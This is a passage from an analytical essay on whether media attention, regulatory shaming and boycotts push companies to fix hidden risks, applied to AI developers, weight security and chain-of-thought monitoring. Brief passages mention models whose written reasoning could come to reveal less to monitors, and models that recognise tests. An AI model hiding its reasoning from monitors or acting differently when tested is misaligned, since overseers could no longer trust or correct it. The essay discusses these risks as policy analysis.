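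Holmstrom and Milgrom also showed that when an employer cannot measure one important task, it can be best to pay a flat wage, with no bonus for the task it can measure. The public cannot do this, because nobody sets the level of public anger. They also recommended putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. An AI company could do the same by giving hidden safety work its own staff and a budget that executives may not divert during a scandal. This would push g towards zero, but the company would have to keep its promise when it was most tempted to break it.

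### Fear of later exposure

How much a company will spend to fix a hidden flaw depends on how likely the flaw is to be exposed and how soon. As a hypothetical example, if a flaw has a 10% chance of being exposed and exposure would cost the company $500 million, it is worth spending up to $50 million on a repair. If the exposure would come in ten years and the company discounts future losses at 20% a year, that figure drops to about $8 million. Managers who expect to have left by then may discount the loss further. Askell and colleagues therefore expect concern for reputation to influence companies that plan to deal with the same customers and regulators for a long time.

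Fear of exposure is also a weak motive when the flaw has not hurt anyone. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, collected newspaper reports of accidents at American chemical plants. They excluded 15 that caused no injury or death, because these were too minor to move even the responsible company's share price. Most hidden AI flaws would resemble those 15 accidents if they were exposed. An unfamiliar technology might get a harsher reaction, as the theory of social amplification predicts, but a company cannot count on that when setting a budget.

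Investors punish harmful negligence. *The Impact of Industrial Incidents on Stock Market Volatility* found that companies' share prices fell more after incidents involving safety violations than after other kinds. The period of alarm was short, as the extra volatility tended to fade within two weeks, but share prices could still have settled at a lower level.

### Paying for a rival's accident

Companies also suffer when a competitor has an accident, because outsiders who cannot tell two firms apart will distrust both. Barnett and King cite an older study of car recalls, which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall. After the Three Mile Island accident, the founding chairman of the American nuclear industry's safety body described each plant operator as "a hostage of each other licensee".

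Barnett and King measured this effect in the chemical industry, using data on 735 companies and 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. The effect grew after a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. Before Bhopal, an average accident at one company lowered the share prices of others in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Afterwards, it lowered them by about 1.1%. The industry responded with Responsible Care, a voluntary programme of safety codes, plant tours and outreach to local officials. Once the programme was running, the loss to rivals became negligible.

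Spillover is a weaker motive for hidden safety work than it first appears, because a company's own precautions do nothing to prevent a rival's accident. It gives the company a reason to want other companies to be careful, but the company can act on that only through joint standards, mutual inspection or lobbying for a law. Spillover also shifts part of the harm from the company's own carelessness onto its competitors.

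Joint action may also repair the industry's image without reducing the danger. Earlier studies had found that members of Responsible Care cut their pollution no faster than other companies, though pollution is an imperfect guide to the risk of an explosion. The programme had no outside auditors in those years. Barnett and King suggest that it worked by reassuring people, but they did not observe the communication directly. They also checked whether memories of Bhopal had faded, and found no sign that time alone explained the change. If they are right, the industry removed much of the shared penalty for accidents without showing that its members had become safer.

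The shared penalty for AI companies will be weakest when customers think they can tell the companies apart. A developer with a good reputation for safety might even gain business from a rival's scandal, so it has a reason to protect that reputation, which depends on what customers can see.

### What the model leaves out

Some people do hidden safety work because they think it matters. Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed that teachers would teach some higher-order thinking without a bonus, and Askell and colleagues describe a company that cares only about profit as a worst case they do not find plausible. In the formula, staff conviction adds to *b*. If it adds 1.5 in the competing case, it has the same effect as the auditor. That effect is fragile, though, because the firm can still reassign the people who care most about weight security to the chatbot.

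The model also assumes that every unit of visible work earns the same reward. In practice, once a company has fixed the chatbot and press coverage has faded, further work on it may earn little, and the engineers can return to hidden work. The loss of hidden work would then be temporary, provided that another scandal does not arrive first. The model also omits the possibility that the company may not know about its own hidden flaws, in which case no value of *b* will get them fixed.

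The model does not cover the largest disasters, and Tsoy's model also excludes catastrophic risks. A company can lose no more than everything it has, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it, a larger disaster adds nothing to the pressure on it. If a company worth $500 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster that would destroy it, its expected loss is $500 million, whether the disaster would do $500 billion of damage to the world or $50 trillion. And if a loss of control left no functioning market or press, nobody could take their business elsewhere.

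## Studies comparing news coverage with the size of a hazard

People depend on the news to learn about dangers they cannot see, so it matters whether coverage grows with the danger. Researchers check this by comparing the number of stories, or another measure of attention, with a measure of the hazard, such as deaths or the amount of a gas in the air.

### The attention cycle in the records

Peters and Hogwood tested Downs's theory against changes to US federal organisations, and found that almost every policy area had one clearly busiest decade. Energy had 4% of its changes in the 1960s and 54% in the 1970s, the decade of the energy crisis. Natural resources had two peaks, with 26% of its changes in the 1930s and 29% in the 1970s, but only 8% in the 1950s. This looks more like the occasional revivals Downs allowed for than a single rise and fall.

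One study dated the peaks in public concern using 79 Gallup polls, taken between 1935 and 1981, that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. Of the twelve policy areas that could be compared, social welfare was the only one where the government moved before the public. Governments seem to respond to what worries the public, but this doesn't show whether the public was worried about the right things.

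Their finding that activity settles at a higher level after the peak has less support than it seems to. The records end in 1982, and activity on the environment, Downs's own example, was highest in the last decade they cover, so they don't show what happened afterwards. Education, one of the five areas behind the finding, was also busiest in that decade. Defence and international affairs peaked in the 1940s because of a world war. Of the other two areas, welfare did settle well above its old level. Transport went from about 20 changes a decade to 22, but the final "decade" in the data is twelve and a half years long, so its yearly rate fell.

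Records grouped by decade are also too coarse to show how long pressure lasts. Three months of public anger would look the same in them as three years.

Climate change is a closer parallel to a hidden AI risk, because nobody can see carbon dioxide and most of its harm comes later. In *Explaining Media and Congressional Attention to Global Climate Change, 1969-2005*, Liu, Lindquist and Vedlitz (2011) tested what drew the attention of the American press and Congress. They used vector autoregression, which predicts each time series from its own past values and those of the others. They measured the problem by the concentration of atmospheric carbon dioxide and an index of extreme weather in the United States, and they also included high-profile international events and new findings from climate science. All of these generally raised attention, although their effects on the press and Congress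 could differ.

So attention to a slow, technical danger is at least somewhat connected to the danger. But carbon dioxide rose throughout the period, from about 325 parts per million to about 380. This rise can help explain why attention grew over several decades, but not why it fell in any particular year.

The rise and fall of coverage may depend on the country as much as on the problem. Brossard, Shanahan and McComas (2004) compared climate coverage in the New York Times and Le Monde between 1987 and 1997 and found Downs's cycle in the American paper but not in the French one.

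### Media storms and Congress

Sudden bursts of coverage may affect politicians differently from steady coverage. In *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017) used records of 31,034 front-page New York Times stories and 15,435 congressional hearings from 1996 to 2006, sorted by topic, and followed 16 domestic topics month by month. They defined a "media storm" as coverage of a topic that rose by at least 150% in a week, took up at least a fifth of the front page and stayed high for at least a week. Examples include coverage of Hurricane Katrina, the Columbine school shooting and the court fight over whether to remove the feeding tube of Terri Schiavo, a Florida woman with severe brain damage.

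When there had been no media storm in the previous three months, a one-percentage-point rise in a topic's share of the front page led to a 0.26-point rise in its share of congressional hearings. The rise was 0.39 points after one storm in that period and about 0.53 after two. Walgrave and colleagues attribute this partly to how Congress works. They argue that committees ignore small signals because they cannot hold a fraction of a hearing, and that once a few politicians take up a subject, others hurry to follow so they don't look late.

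These figures measure how Congress reacted to each increase in coverage, not how many hearings it held. The same equation subtracts 2.4 points for each storm, so it predicts more hearings after a storm than after the same amount of steady coverage only if the topic filled more than about 18% of the front page over three months (2.40 ÷ 0.134). The average topic filled about 3%. Storms and heavy coverage also overlap so much that the model may not separate their effects reliably, and it explains only about 5% of the monthly variation within a topic. The extra effect of a storm is probably real, but it seems to matter only for the very biggest stories.

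This finding is discouraging for hidden AI risks. One careful article a month about chain-of-thought monitoring would never come near the threshold, even if the articles were all correct and continued for two years. The same facts might get a hearing within weeks if they came out during heavy coverage of something else. Public concern, as measured by Gallup, had no detectable effect on hearings once the researchers took coverage into account, so public worry may not make up for a lack of coverage.

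### Deaths and headlines

Causes of death are among the easiest hazards to compare with news coverage, because the authorities count deaths by cause. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared deaths from 15 causes in the United States in 2023 with coverage of those causes in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website. It counted only articles that mentioned a cause several times, to exclude obituaries and passing remarks.

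Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths and received 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism together received more than half. In the New York Times, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was more than 18,000 times. Accidents were covered more proportionately, making up 7.8% of deaths and 9.7% of the newspaper's coverage.

The three outlets differ widely in their politics but divided their attention among causes of death in much the same way, so competition between them evidently did little to correct the imbalance. If the press as a whole neglects a hidden AI risk, a reader who switches newspapers may not learn any more about it.

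Isch's *Death in the news* used monthly figures for 14 causes of death between 1999 and 2020 to examine whether coverage responds when a hazard grows, which data from a single year cannot show. The data included 823,406 articles from major American news outlets, according to Gardiner and Allan's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*. Changes in the number of deaths accounted for only about 2% of the changes in coverage. Coverage of Alzheimer's disease roughly followed deaths from it, but coverage of cancer did not.

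Heart disease received one article for every 323 deaths, while terrorism received 36 articles for every death, or roughly 11,600 times as much coverage per death.

Newspapers have good reasons not to match their coverage to the number of deaths. Heart disease kills nearly 2,000 Americans a day, but the figure changes so little from one day to the next that it is rarely news. Deaths in the past year are also a poor measure of a hazard that is occasionally far worse. Terrorists killed 16 people in the United States in 2023 and nearly 3,000 on one morning in 2001. An editor who matched coverage to the past year's deaths would have ignored terrorism in the summer of 2001 and would print nothing today about losing control of AI. Some of the apparent bias in these studies may therefore be a sensible interest in rare disasters. Hidden AI risks are potentially rare disasters too, but the lack of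 pictures makes them harder to cover.

Coverage also differs in who is expected to reduce the risk. Isch sorted 1,540 articles by the remedies they mentioned. Articles about homicide and other sensational risks tended to discuss laws and policies, while those about chronic illness tended to discuss diet, exercise and other things readers could do for themselves. Articles that focus on what readers can do put little pressure on any institution. The same is true of advice to double-check a chatbot's answers, because it leaves users to catch the errors.

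It is less clear how far skewed coverage distorts what people believe. Our World in Data cites a Pew survey in which 33% of Americans who often followed local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 10% of those who rarely followed it. But worried people may read more about crime. Becker (2024) describes research at the Technical University of Munich which found that deaths among the people around us affect our sense of risk more than the media do. That is reassuring about heart disease, since most adults know somebody who has had it, but less so about stolen model weights, since nobody has a friend or relative who was hurt by them.

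### Disasters on busy news days

Coverage of a disaster depends partly on what else is happening that day. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, studied about 5,000 natural disasters worldwide between 1968 and 2002. They looked at two factors unrelated to how badly the victims needed help: how crowded the news was, measured by the time American television broadcasts gave to their top three stories, and whether the disaster happened during the Olympic Games.

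A disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many deaths to have the same chance of coverage as one on an ordinary day. The American government was also less likely to send relief when other news was competing for attention. Because the timing of disasters doesn't depend on what else is in the news, this is much better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation between coverage and aid. It also supports Hilgartner and Bosk's view that a problem can lose attention without anyone tiring of it.

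The type of disaster mattered even more. A food shortage had to kill about 40,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of coverage. Famines kill slowly, so they are a better guide than volcanoes to how the press might treat a gradual loss of the ability to monitor AI models.

In *Media Coverage of Hazard Events*, Freudenburg, Coleman and colleagues (1996) compared coverage of 128 hazard events with objective measures of their severity. They found that more severe events got more coverage, contrary to the common complaint that reporters ignore the facts and cover whatever is frightening.

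The two results are compatible, because Freudenburg and his colleagues compared events with one another. A chemical explosion that kills twenty people will usually get more coverage than one that kills two, but both may get far more than a chemical that shortens thousands of lives without exploding. Their result is some reason to expect coverage of AI accidents to grow with the damage. We can infer little from it about a risk that has not yet caused an accident, because their study would not have included such a risk.

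### What the news covers when it covers AI

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles that described a negative effect of AI. The articles came from news outlets in 27 countries and were published between January 2022 and October 2024. The language model GPT-4o summarised the harms in each article and sorted them into categories.

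About half of the articles (50.6%) mentioned societal risks, mainly economic harm such as lost jobs, and the use of AI to deceive people and manipulate politics. About a third (32.9%) mentioned legal and rights-related risks such as invasion of privacy and discrimination. Cognitive risks, including emotional harm and relying too much on AI, appeared in 14.2%, and unsafe content such as sexual images of children in 8.3%. Existential risks, including loss of control, appeared in 7.2%, and environmental risks in 1.9%.

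The figure for existential risks is probably a little high. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 harms by hand to check GPT-4o's labels. GPT-4o identified 95% of the harms they considered existential, but a quarter of those it labelled existential were something else. If it made the same mistakes throughout, the true share would be nearer 6%.

The published shares exclude technical ("system and operational") risks because GPT-4o recognised only about half of those the researchers had identified by hand. The hand-sorted sample of 1,060 harms gives a rough idea of their share. Security risks made up 2.7% and safety risks 1.6%, compared with 13.2% for economic risks. Weight security and chain-of-thought monitoring had no categories of their own.

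*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same researchers, covered 12,385 articles from six countries over the same period. It used a different list of risks, taken from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that combines 56 earlier classifications. An article could mention several types of risk.

| Type of risk | Share of all articles | Lowest country | Highest country |
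|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36% | Israel, 25% | South Africa, 45% |
| Malicious use | 33% | United States, 31% | Australia, 39% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20% | India, 16% | Israel, 26% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 19% | Australia, 14% | Israel, 21% |
| Misinformation | 19% | Israel, 15% | Australia, 22% |
| Privacy and security | 15% | United States, 14% | Israel, 19% |
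| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 9% | Israel, 6% | United Kingdom, 11% |

The 19% for system safety covers more than hidden risks. The category puts AI systems that pursue their own goals together with ones that are simply unreliable, so a story about a chatbot with weak guardrails counts as much as a story about a model deceiving its developers. "Privacy and security" likewise combines leaks of personal data, which readers can easily imagine happening to them, with weaknesses in the AI systems themselves. A reader could see many stories in both categories and never read about who can copy a model's weights.

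Politics affects these shares, though not always in the expected direction. Among American outlets, 43% of articles in right-leaning publications mentioned malicious use, compared with 36% in left-leaning ones. For discrimination and toxic content, the figures were 36% and 25%. But right-leaning outlets often wrote about chatbots biased against conservatives, while left-leaning ones wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour. Two groups could therefore be equally concerned about "AI bias" but make incompatible demands of the same company.

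Coverage of existential risk was less politically divided. In the 27-country study, the topic appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of articles from left-leaning ones. Both groups gave it far less attention than they gave to jobs, elections and fake images.

Allaham and colleagues also compared the news with academic research on AI risks. Researchers gave more emphasis to technical failures, and reporters to harms that people could already see. For example, 46% of academic papers mentioned misinformation, the lowest share of the seven types, but it played a larger part in the news. This difference doesn't show that the media are wrong, because the number of papers that mention a risk measures researchers' attention, which is also subject to fashion.

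Both studies probably miss some of the best reporting on technical risks. For the six-country study, researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had found, partly because many of the rest were behind paywalls, which specialist publications often use. Both samples also end in October 2024, before the surge of public attention in September 2026. The share of stories about extinction or loss of control may well be higher now, but that wouldn't show that the shares for weight security and monitoring have also risen.

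### Why nobody can calculate the mismatch for AI

Researchers can compare a cause of death's share of news coverage with its share of deaths, but they have no agreed measure of how large the risk of losing control over AI is.

A 10% chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people within ten years amounts to an average of 80 million expected deaths a year, more than the world now suffers from all causes. A 0.001% chance amounts to 8,000 a year. If existential risk appears in about 7% of critical articles about AI, an expert who holds the first estimate will think the press is wildly negligent, while one who holds the second may think it is alarmist. More articles would not settle their disagreement, which also depends on whether they count future generations and outcomes short of death.

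The hazard from stolen model weights is hard to measure for a different reason. Even if everyone knew how many models thieves had copied, the harm would depend on who had them and what they did next, so one theft might lead to nothing and another to a serious attack.

Researchers could still compare news coverage of AI risk with an indicator that should rise along with the danger, as Liu and colleagues did for climate change. They used carbon dioxide, which worked as an indicator even though people still disagreed about how much damage it would do. For AI, the UK AI Security Institute already tracks several properties that make it possible to monitor a model's reasoning. If those properties kept weakening for three years while coverage of the subject stayed flat, that would be good evidence that public attention was not growing with the risk. Keeping the measurements comparable would be harder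 than it was for carbon dioxide between 1969 and 2005, because a test of an AI model may mean something different once the model can recognise that it is a test.

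## Natural experiments on publicity and what firms do

Companies that get bad publicity have usually behaved worse than companies that don't, so comparing the two shows little about the effect of publicity. Comparing a company before and after publicity can also mislead. If a factory cleans up after a critical article, the article may have caused the clean-up, or angry neighbours may have prompted both. In a natural experiment, researchers avoid these problems by comparing similar companies, only some of which were exposed to publicity through an accident of rules, place or timing. The best of these studies, on dangerous workplaces and factory pollution, are the strongest evidence that publicity can make companies fix problems their customers can't see.

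### A press release about the plant next door

In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces, set a common rule for publicizing violations. When an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions, officials were supposed to send local newspapers and trade magazines a press release naming the company and describing the violations. OSHA's director called the policy "regulation by shaming". That year, readers in Gainesville, Georgia, learned that a poultry plant was missing guardrails and used flexible cords where it should have had fixed wiring.

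*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) uses an OSHA penalty cutoff to study the effect of publicity. A workplace with $41,000 in penalties, just above the cutoff, is probably about as dangerous as one with $39,000, but it was much more likely to appear in the newspaper. OSHA had not announced the cutoff, so companies had no reason to negotiate their penalties below it, and penalties did not bunch on either side. Johnson counted the violations that inspectors found over the next three years at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres, whose managers had probably seen any news coverage. If publicity made no difference, inspectors should have found similar numbers of violations near workplaces just above and just below the cutoff.

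Neighbours of workplaces just above the cutoff had 0.40 fewer violations per inspection. But officials often ignored the rule, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of an actual press release, about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection. Inspectors normally found about 2.3, so this is a fall of 73%.

The figures in Johnson's appendix imply a wide margin of error, from a fall of about a fifth to an impossible fall of more than 100%. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. When Johnson repeated the analysis with made-up cutoffs, the effect disappeared. It was also absent before 2009 in the regions that had not yet adopted the $40,000 rule.

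Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. This number depends on the size of the area counted. As he explained in Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming*, about 311 inspections of workplaces in the same industry take place within 31 miles (50 kilometres) after a press release. Johnson's 2017 draft counted only the 20 or so inspections within five kilometres, and estimated that a press release was equivalent to "at least 40" inspections. Every press release began with an inspection, so an agency would still need to inspect workplaces to have anything to publicise.

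The improvement also lasted much longer than Downs's theory would predict. Neighbouring workplaces did about as well in the third year as in the first six months, although the estimates for each period are rough. OSHA kept sending out press releases, which probably maintained the threat of publicity after people had forgotten any one story. Employers evidently did more than fix their paperwork, because the most dangerous violations, those scoring 10 out of 10 for the likelihood of a severe accident, fell at least as steeply as the rest, and serious injuries fell too.

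Johnson's study is mainly about companies that wanted to avoid being named next, and there is less evidence about the companies OSHA had already named. Inspectors found fewer violations when they returned to those workplaces, but the effect was no longer clear once Johnson left out inspections that followed a complaint, a referral or an accident.

Johnson also tried to work out what those companies feared. Violations not described in the press release fell by as many per inspection as those that were, though by a smaller percentage because they had been more common to begin with. If the companies had simply expected an inspection of their own, they should have concentrated on the violations described in the press release. The strength of local unions made a clearer difference. Where unions were strong, a press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations at similar workplaces within ten kilometres,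 but where they were weak it led to no improvement. He concludes that employers were trying to head off workers who might demand repairs, ask for higher pay or leave.

This evidence is only suggestive because areas with strong unions differ in other ways. Employers may also have worried about people other than workers. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports that Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer one week after a press release about it. Company lawyers also told OSHA's former director that their clients feared the press release more than the fine. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) points out that the decline of unions and local newspapers may since have weakened this kind of pressure.

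### Having a newspaper nearby

After the Bhopal disaster, Congress required American factories to report their emissions of listed toxic chemicals every year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory. According to The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory* (2012), the inventory was meant to give neighbours, consumers and activists the facts they needed to pressure polluters. Many of the emissions are legal, so a company that cuts them is often responding to something other than the threat of a fine.

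Campa (2018), in *Press and leaks*, combined these figures for 1996 to 2009 with the locations and contents of local newspapers. Reporters are more likely to write about plants close to their offices, so plants with more newspapers nearby run a greater risk of coverage. Campa found that these plants had lower emissions, but only in industries that make consumer goods.

Newspapers tend to be in places with well-informed, politically active residents, who might demand cleaner factories anyway. Universities are in similar places, so Campa repeated the analysis with universities instead of newspapers. Pacific Standard's *Why the Decline of Newspapers Is Bad for the Environment* reports that plants near more universities did not have lower emissions.

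Campa also followed plants before and after a newspaper wrote about their emissions. In the years before an article, these plants' emissions showed no sign of a different trend from those of plants without coverage. Afterwards, the covered plants that made consumer goods cut their emissions by 29% relative to plants without coverage.

Two Chevron refineries illustrate the pattern. Between 2003 and 2008, local newspapers ran 15 articles on the toxic emissions of a refinery in Contra Costa County, California, and none on a refinery in Jackson County, Mississippi, which had emitted slightly more in 2003. Campa reports in an early draft that by 2009 emissions had fallen by 50% at the California refinery and 7% at the Mississippi refinery. The two states differ in many ways besides newspaper coverage, so this comparison proves little by itself.

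This is weaker evidence than Johnson's, because editors chose which plants to write about. A local campaign that began at about the same time could have led to both the article and the cut. Companies also compile the emissions figures themselves, so part of the fall could come from changes in reporting rather than lower emissions.

Coverage was also rare. Campa searched for articles about the annual figures and found that only 4% of the 20 biggest polluters in each state had received any, although the government had already collected the data and anyone could look it up. Some plants may have cleaned up to stay out of the newspaper, so rare coverage doesn't prove that pressure was weak. But the threat of an article had evidently not been enough for these plants, which were still among the worst in their state. Newspapers also made only a small difference to total pollution, even though an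 article could make a large difference to one plant. Campa estimated in an early draft that total emissions would have been only about 3% higher with no newspapers near any plant, and 11% higher in industries that sell final goods.

If newspapers restrain companies, misconduct should rise when a newspaper closes. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter) tested this using 33 closures of US daily newspapers. It tracked the local facilities of publicly traded companies for three years before and after each closure, and compared them with facilities in places where no newspaper had closed. After a closure, violations of federal rules rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%.

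A weak local economy might cause a newspaper to close and also increase misconduct at factories. The researchers therefore looked separately at closures linked to the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising from newspapers and had no obvious connection with factory safety. Misconduct rose after these closures too. The effect was concentrated in counties with only one local newspaper, and among companies that were large or often in the news.

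Heese and colleagues take the gap between the 1.1% rise in violations and the 15.2% rise in penalties as a sign that violations became more serious, but the gap may come from how they transformed the data. Most facilities have no violations in most years, so the researchers added one to every count and every dollar amount before taking logarithms. If a closure led to 16 extra violations a year per 1,000 facilities, each with the typical penalty of $15,000, the average of ln(1 + violations) would rise by 0.016 × ln 2, or about 0.011, and the average of ln(1 + penalties) would rise by 0.016 × ln 15,001, or about 0.15. Both are close to the published results, even though the violations in this example are no more serious than before. Since the average facility had 0.16 violations a year, the true increase in violations would be about 10% rather than 1.1%. The full increase could be larger still,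 because the data omit undetected violations.

### When the published number is not the danger

The Toxics Release Inventory reports emissions in pounds, and a pound of one chemical can be far more harmful than a pound of another. News reports usually give the total pounds. A company that wants better coverage can therefore cut a fairly harmless chemical it emits in large amounts and keep emitting a small amount of a very toxic one.

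It is uncertain whether companies improve the figures the public sees more than they reduce the harm. In 1995 the EPA added 243 chemicals to the Toxics Release Inventory, which newly required thousands of plants to disclose their emissions of those chemicals. *How Firms Respond to Mandatory Information Disclosure* (Doshi, Dowell and Toffel, 2011) compared how different kinds of plants responded over the next few years. In the February 2011 draft, large plants did better than small ones on total pounds emitted, but not significantly better when the researchers weighted air emissions by toxicity. The researchers suggested that this might be greenwashing.

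This is thin evidence that pressure follows the published number. Releases of the new chemicals rose at both large and small plants, but more slowly at the large ones. A difference that is not statistically significant may still exist. The conclusion about size also changed before the article was published in 2013. In a revised version from 2012, Doshi and colleagues found that large plants improved more slowly than small ones where there were few other plants nearby, and at a similar rate elsewhere. They suggest that a dominant local employer can resist pressure. Plants owned by publicly traded companies also did worse than privately owned ones, perhaps because shareholders wanted quick returns. If that holds for AI, selling shares to the public could make a developer less responsive to criticism of its hidden risks.

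Nursing homes provide better evidence. *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) found that after the US government began publishing report cards on nursing homes, their scores improved on the aspects of care the cards covered and got worse on the aspects left out. Lu found no sign that the homes had cut the resources they put into care, so they had probably moved effort from the unreported aspects to the reported ones, as the multitask model predicts when two kinds of work compete. Lu (2023) later told a US Senate committee that medical providers can also raise their scores by selecting which patients they accept.

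Improvements can be brief as well as narrow. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* reports that nursing homes improved on several core measures for an inspection, and that nearly all of the improvement disappeared as soon as the inspection ended.

Publishing better hazard assessments may help. In a study described by Georgia Tech, facilities cut emissions by an extra 4% on average for chemicals whose assessed hazard rose, compared with those whose assessed hazard fell. The researchers could not show that the new assessments caused the cuts, but the pattern is consistent with companies paying some attention to how dangerous a chemical is, not only to how much of it they release.

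### What the successes had in common

In the successful cases, a government had usually detected the problem before the public got involved. OSHA's inspectors had the legal power to enter a factory and see that it had no guardrails. Reporters who wrote about emissions started with figures that companies had to disclose by law. So these studies measure what publicity adds to a system of inspection or compulsory reporting, and they are much weaker evidence about what publicity could do without such a system.

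The stories also named a particular plant, which workers could penalize where unions were strong and shoppers could penalize if they bought its product. The same kind of information had no detectable effect where unions were weak or where a plant sold to other businesses.

OSHA's rule also tied publicity to the seriousness of the problem. Only about 1% of inspections led to penalties above the cutoff, so a company got a press release for being unusually dangerous, whether or not an editor would have found the story interesting. By contrast, coverage of toxic emissions depended partly on a plant's distance from a newsroom, which is unrelated to the harm the plant does.

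### Which conditions hold for hidden AI risks

| Hidden risk | Is there an official measure? | Can the public name an offender? | Who could make it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak security for model weights | Inspectors could check it, but outsiders mostly rely on what companies disclose | Yes, since there are few leading developers | Staff and large customers |
| Reasoning that is becoming harder to monitor | Researchers have partial measures | Possibly, one model at a time | Customers, but they may prefer the more capable model |
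| A future loss of control | No agreed measure exists | Not before something goes wrong | Everyone in principle, but no obvious group |

Model weight security comes closest to meeting the conditions, since an inspector could check it much as OSHA checks for guardrails. AI engineers also have plenty of bargaining power because rival companies want to hire them. But a theft of weights might hurt them no more than anybody else, whereas factory workers who demand a guardrail are protecting their own hands.

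Unlike publishing a factory's emissions, publishing a detailed report on an AI company's weak security would make the problem worse by helping thieves. An inspector would have to wait until the company had fixed the flaw or publish only a grade, which would give reporters much less to write about than a missing guardrail does.

Publishing a score for how well a model's chain of thought can be monitored could backfire. Training can give a model more control over what its written reasoning shows, so a developer under pressure to raise its score might end up with a model whose reasoning reads well but reveals less. Similarly, a factory can cut the total pounds of chemicals it emits while still emitting the most toxic ones. Managers who read OSHA's press releases also knew how to fix the problem, for example by installing a guardrail, but nobody has an equally reliable way to keep a model's reasoning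 easy to monitor as the model becomes more capable.

Loss of control has no local victims to complain about it, which may weaken public pressure on firms. The Regulatory Review raised a similar doubt about greenhouse gases, since toxic chemicals worry a plant's neighbours but carbon dioxide affects the whole world. That doubt was only partly justified, because after Britain required listed companies to disclose their carbon emissions in 2013, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to a comparison group of European firms. But firms have no unit like the tonne for reporting loss of control.

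The number of companies matters too. Each year, OSHA and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1% of the 8 million workplaces they cover, so one local story could surprise many managers. The heads of leading AI companies already expect to be in the news, and they may learn little from another story. But a handful of AI developers would be hard for reporters to overlook, unlike the biggest polluters, 96% of which they missed.

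It is also uncertain whether anger about a visible AI problem would lead firms to fix a hidden one, because in most of these studies the researchers measured the same danger that was publicized. The nearest evidence is mixed. OSHA's press releases reduced safety violations they had not mentioned, but Johnson's 2017 draft found no improvement in other industries, even at nearby workplaces. In nursing homes, the unpublished aspects of care got worse.

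## Studies of boycotts and customer revolts

In most cases where publicity made workplaces safer or factories cleaner, officials had already measured the danger. A boycott can start without officials. Activists accuse a company of wrongdoing, usually through the press, and ask its customers to stop buying. Researchers have studied hundreds of boycotts, and there is now some evidence about AI customers too, because many ChatGPT users deleted the app in protest in February 2026.

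### How often boycotts succeed

King's *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011) studied 133 boycotts of publicly traded companies in the United States between 1990 and 2005. Some boycotts had several targets, so he analysed 177 cases. About a quarter won a concession, according to *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), a summary from the Kellogg School, the business school where King taught.

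A concession meant that within six months the company had publicly acknowledged the boycotters' concerns and promised to meet their demands. The demands King describes were easy to check. In 2001 Toyota withdrew an advertisement that Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition considered racist, and anyone could see whether it was still running. Disney, after a 1997 boycott over its record of hiring Latino executives, said it would promote eight, and a reporter could count them. If an AI company promised to guard its model weights better, the boycotters would be unable to check whether it had.

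King asked why boycotts work if consumers go on buying, and concluded that they work through publicity. Companies were more likely to concede when newspapers kept covering the boycott, whether the articles were friendly or hostile to the company. A fall in the share price also seemed to predict concessions, but the link became statistically uncertain once King accounted for the number of articles.

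To measure investors' reactions, King compared each company's share price with the price predicted from its past relationship to the market. Over the two days starting with the announcement of a boycott, the average company's shares fell 0.46% below that prediction. In his analysis, each earlier article made the reaction to the next day of coverage about 0.7 percentage points worse, so a company with three earlier articles would do about 2.1 points worse on that day than a company with none. With other factors at their average, a new day of coverage went with a slight rise of 0.37%, which turned into a fall only as articles accumulated. The Kellogg School's summary simplifies this to a further 0.7% fall for each day of national coverage.

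Most boycotts received little further press coverage after they were announced. In the six months after the announcement, the five newspapers King searched ran an average of 0.59 further articles per target, and no target got more than six. A company that waited out the first week could usually expect the national press to move on, so boycotts do poorly on the duration test.

The 0.7 figure may also overstate the effect of coverage itself. More serious accusations probably attract more articles and also worry investors more, and King had no measure of seriousness. His method also could not have been used on OpenAI or Anthropic in early 2026, because neither had publicly traded shares.

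### Boycotts that nobody wrote about

King's sample includes only boycotts that appeared at least once in the New York Times, Washington Post, Wall Street Journal, Chicago Tribune or Los Angeles Times. He argues that this makes his estimate of the effect of coverage conservative, which may be right. But the success rate of one in four applies only to boycotts prominent enough to make the national news. If, for illustration, these newspapers ignored four boycotts out of five and none of those succeeded, the true success rate would be 5%. The data also understate success in one way, because they leave out companies that give in privately to the threat of a boycott.

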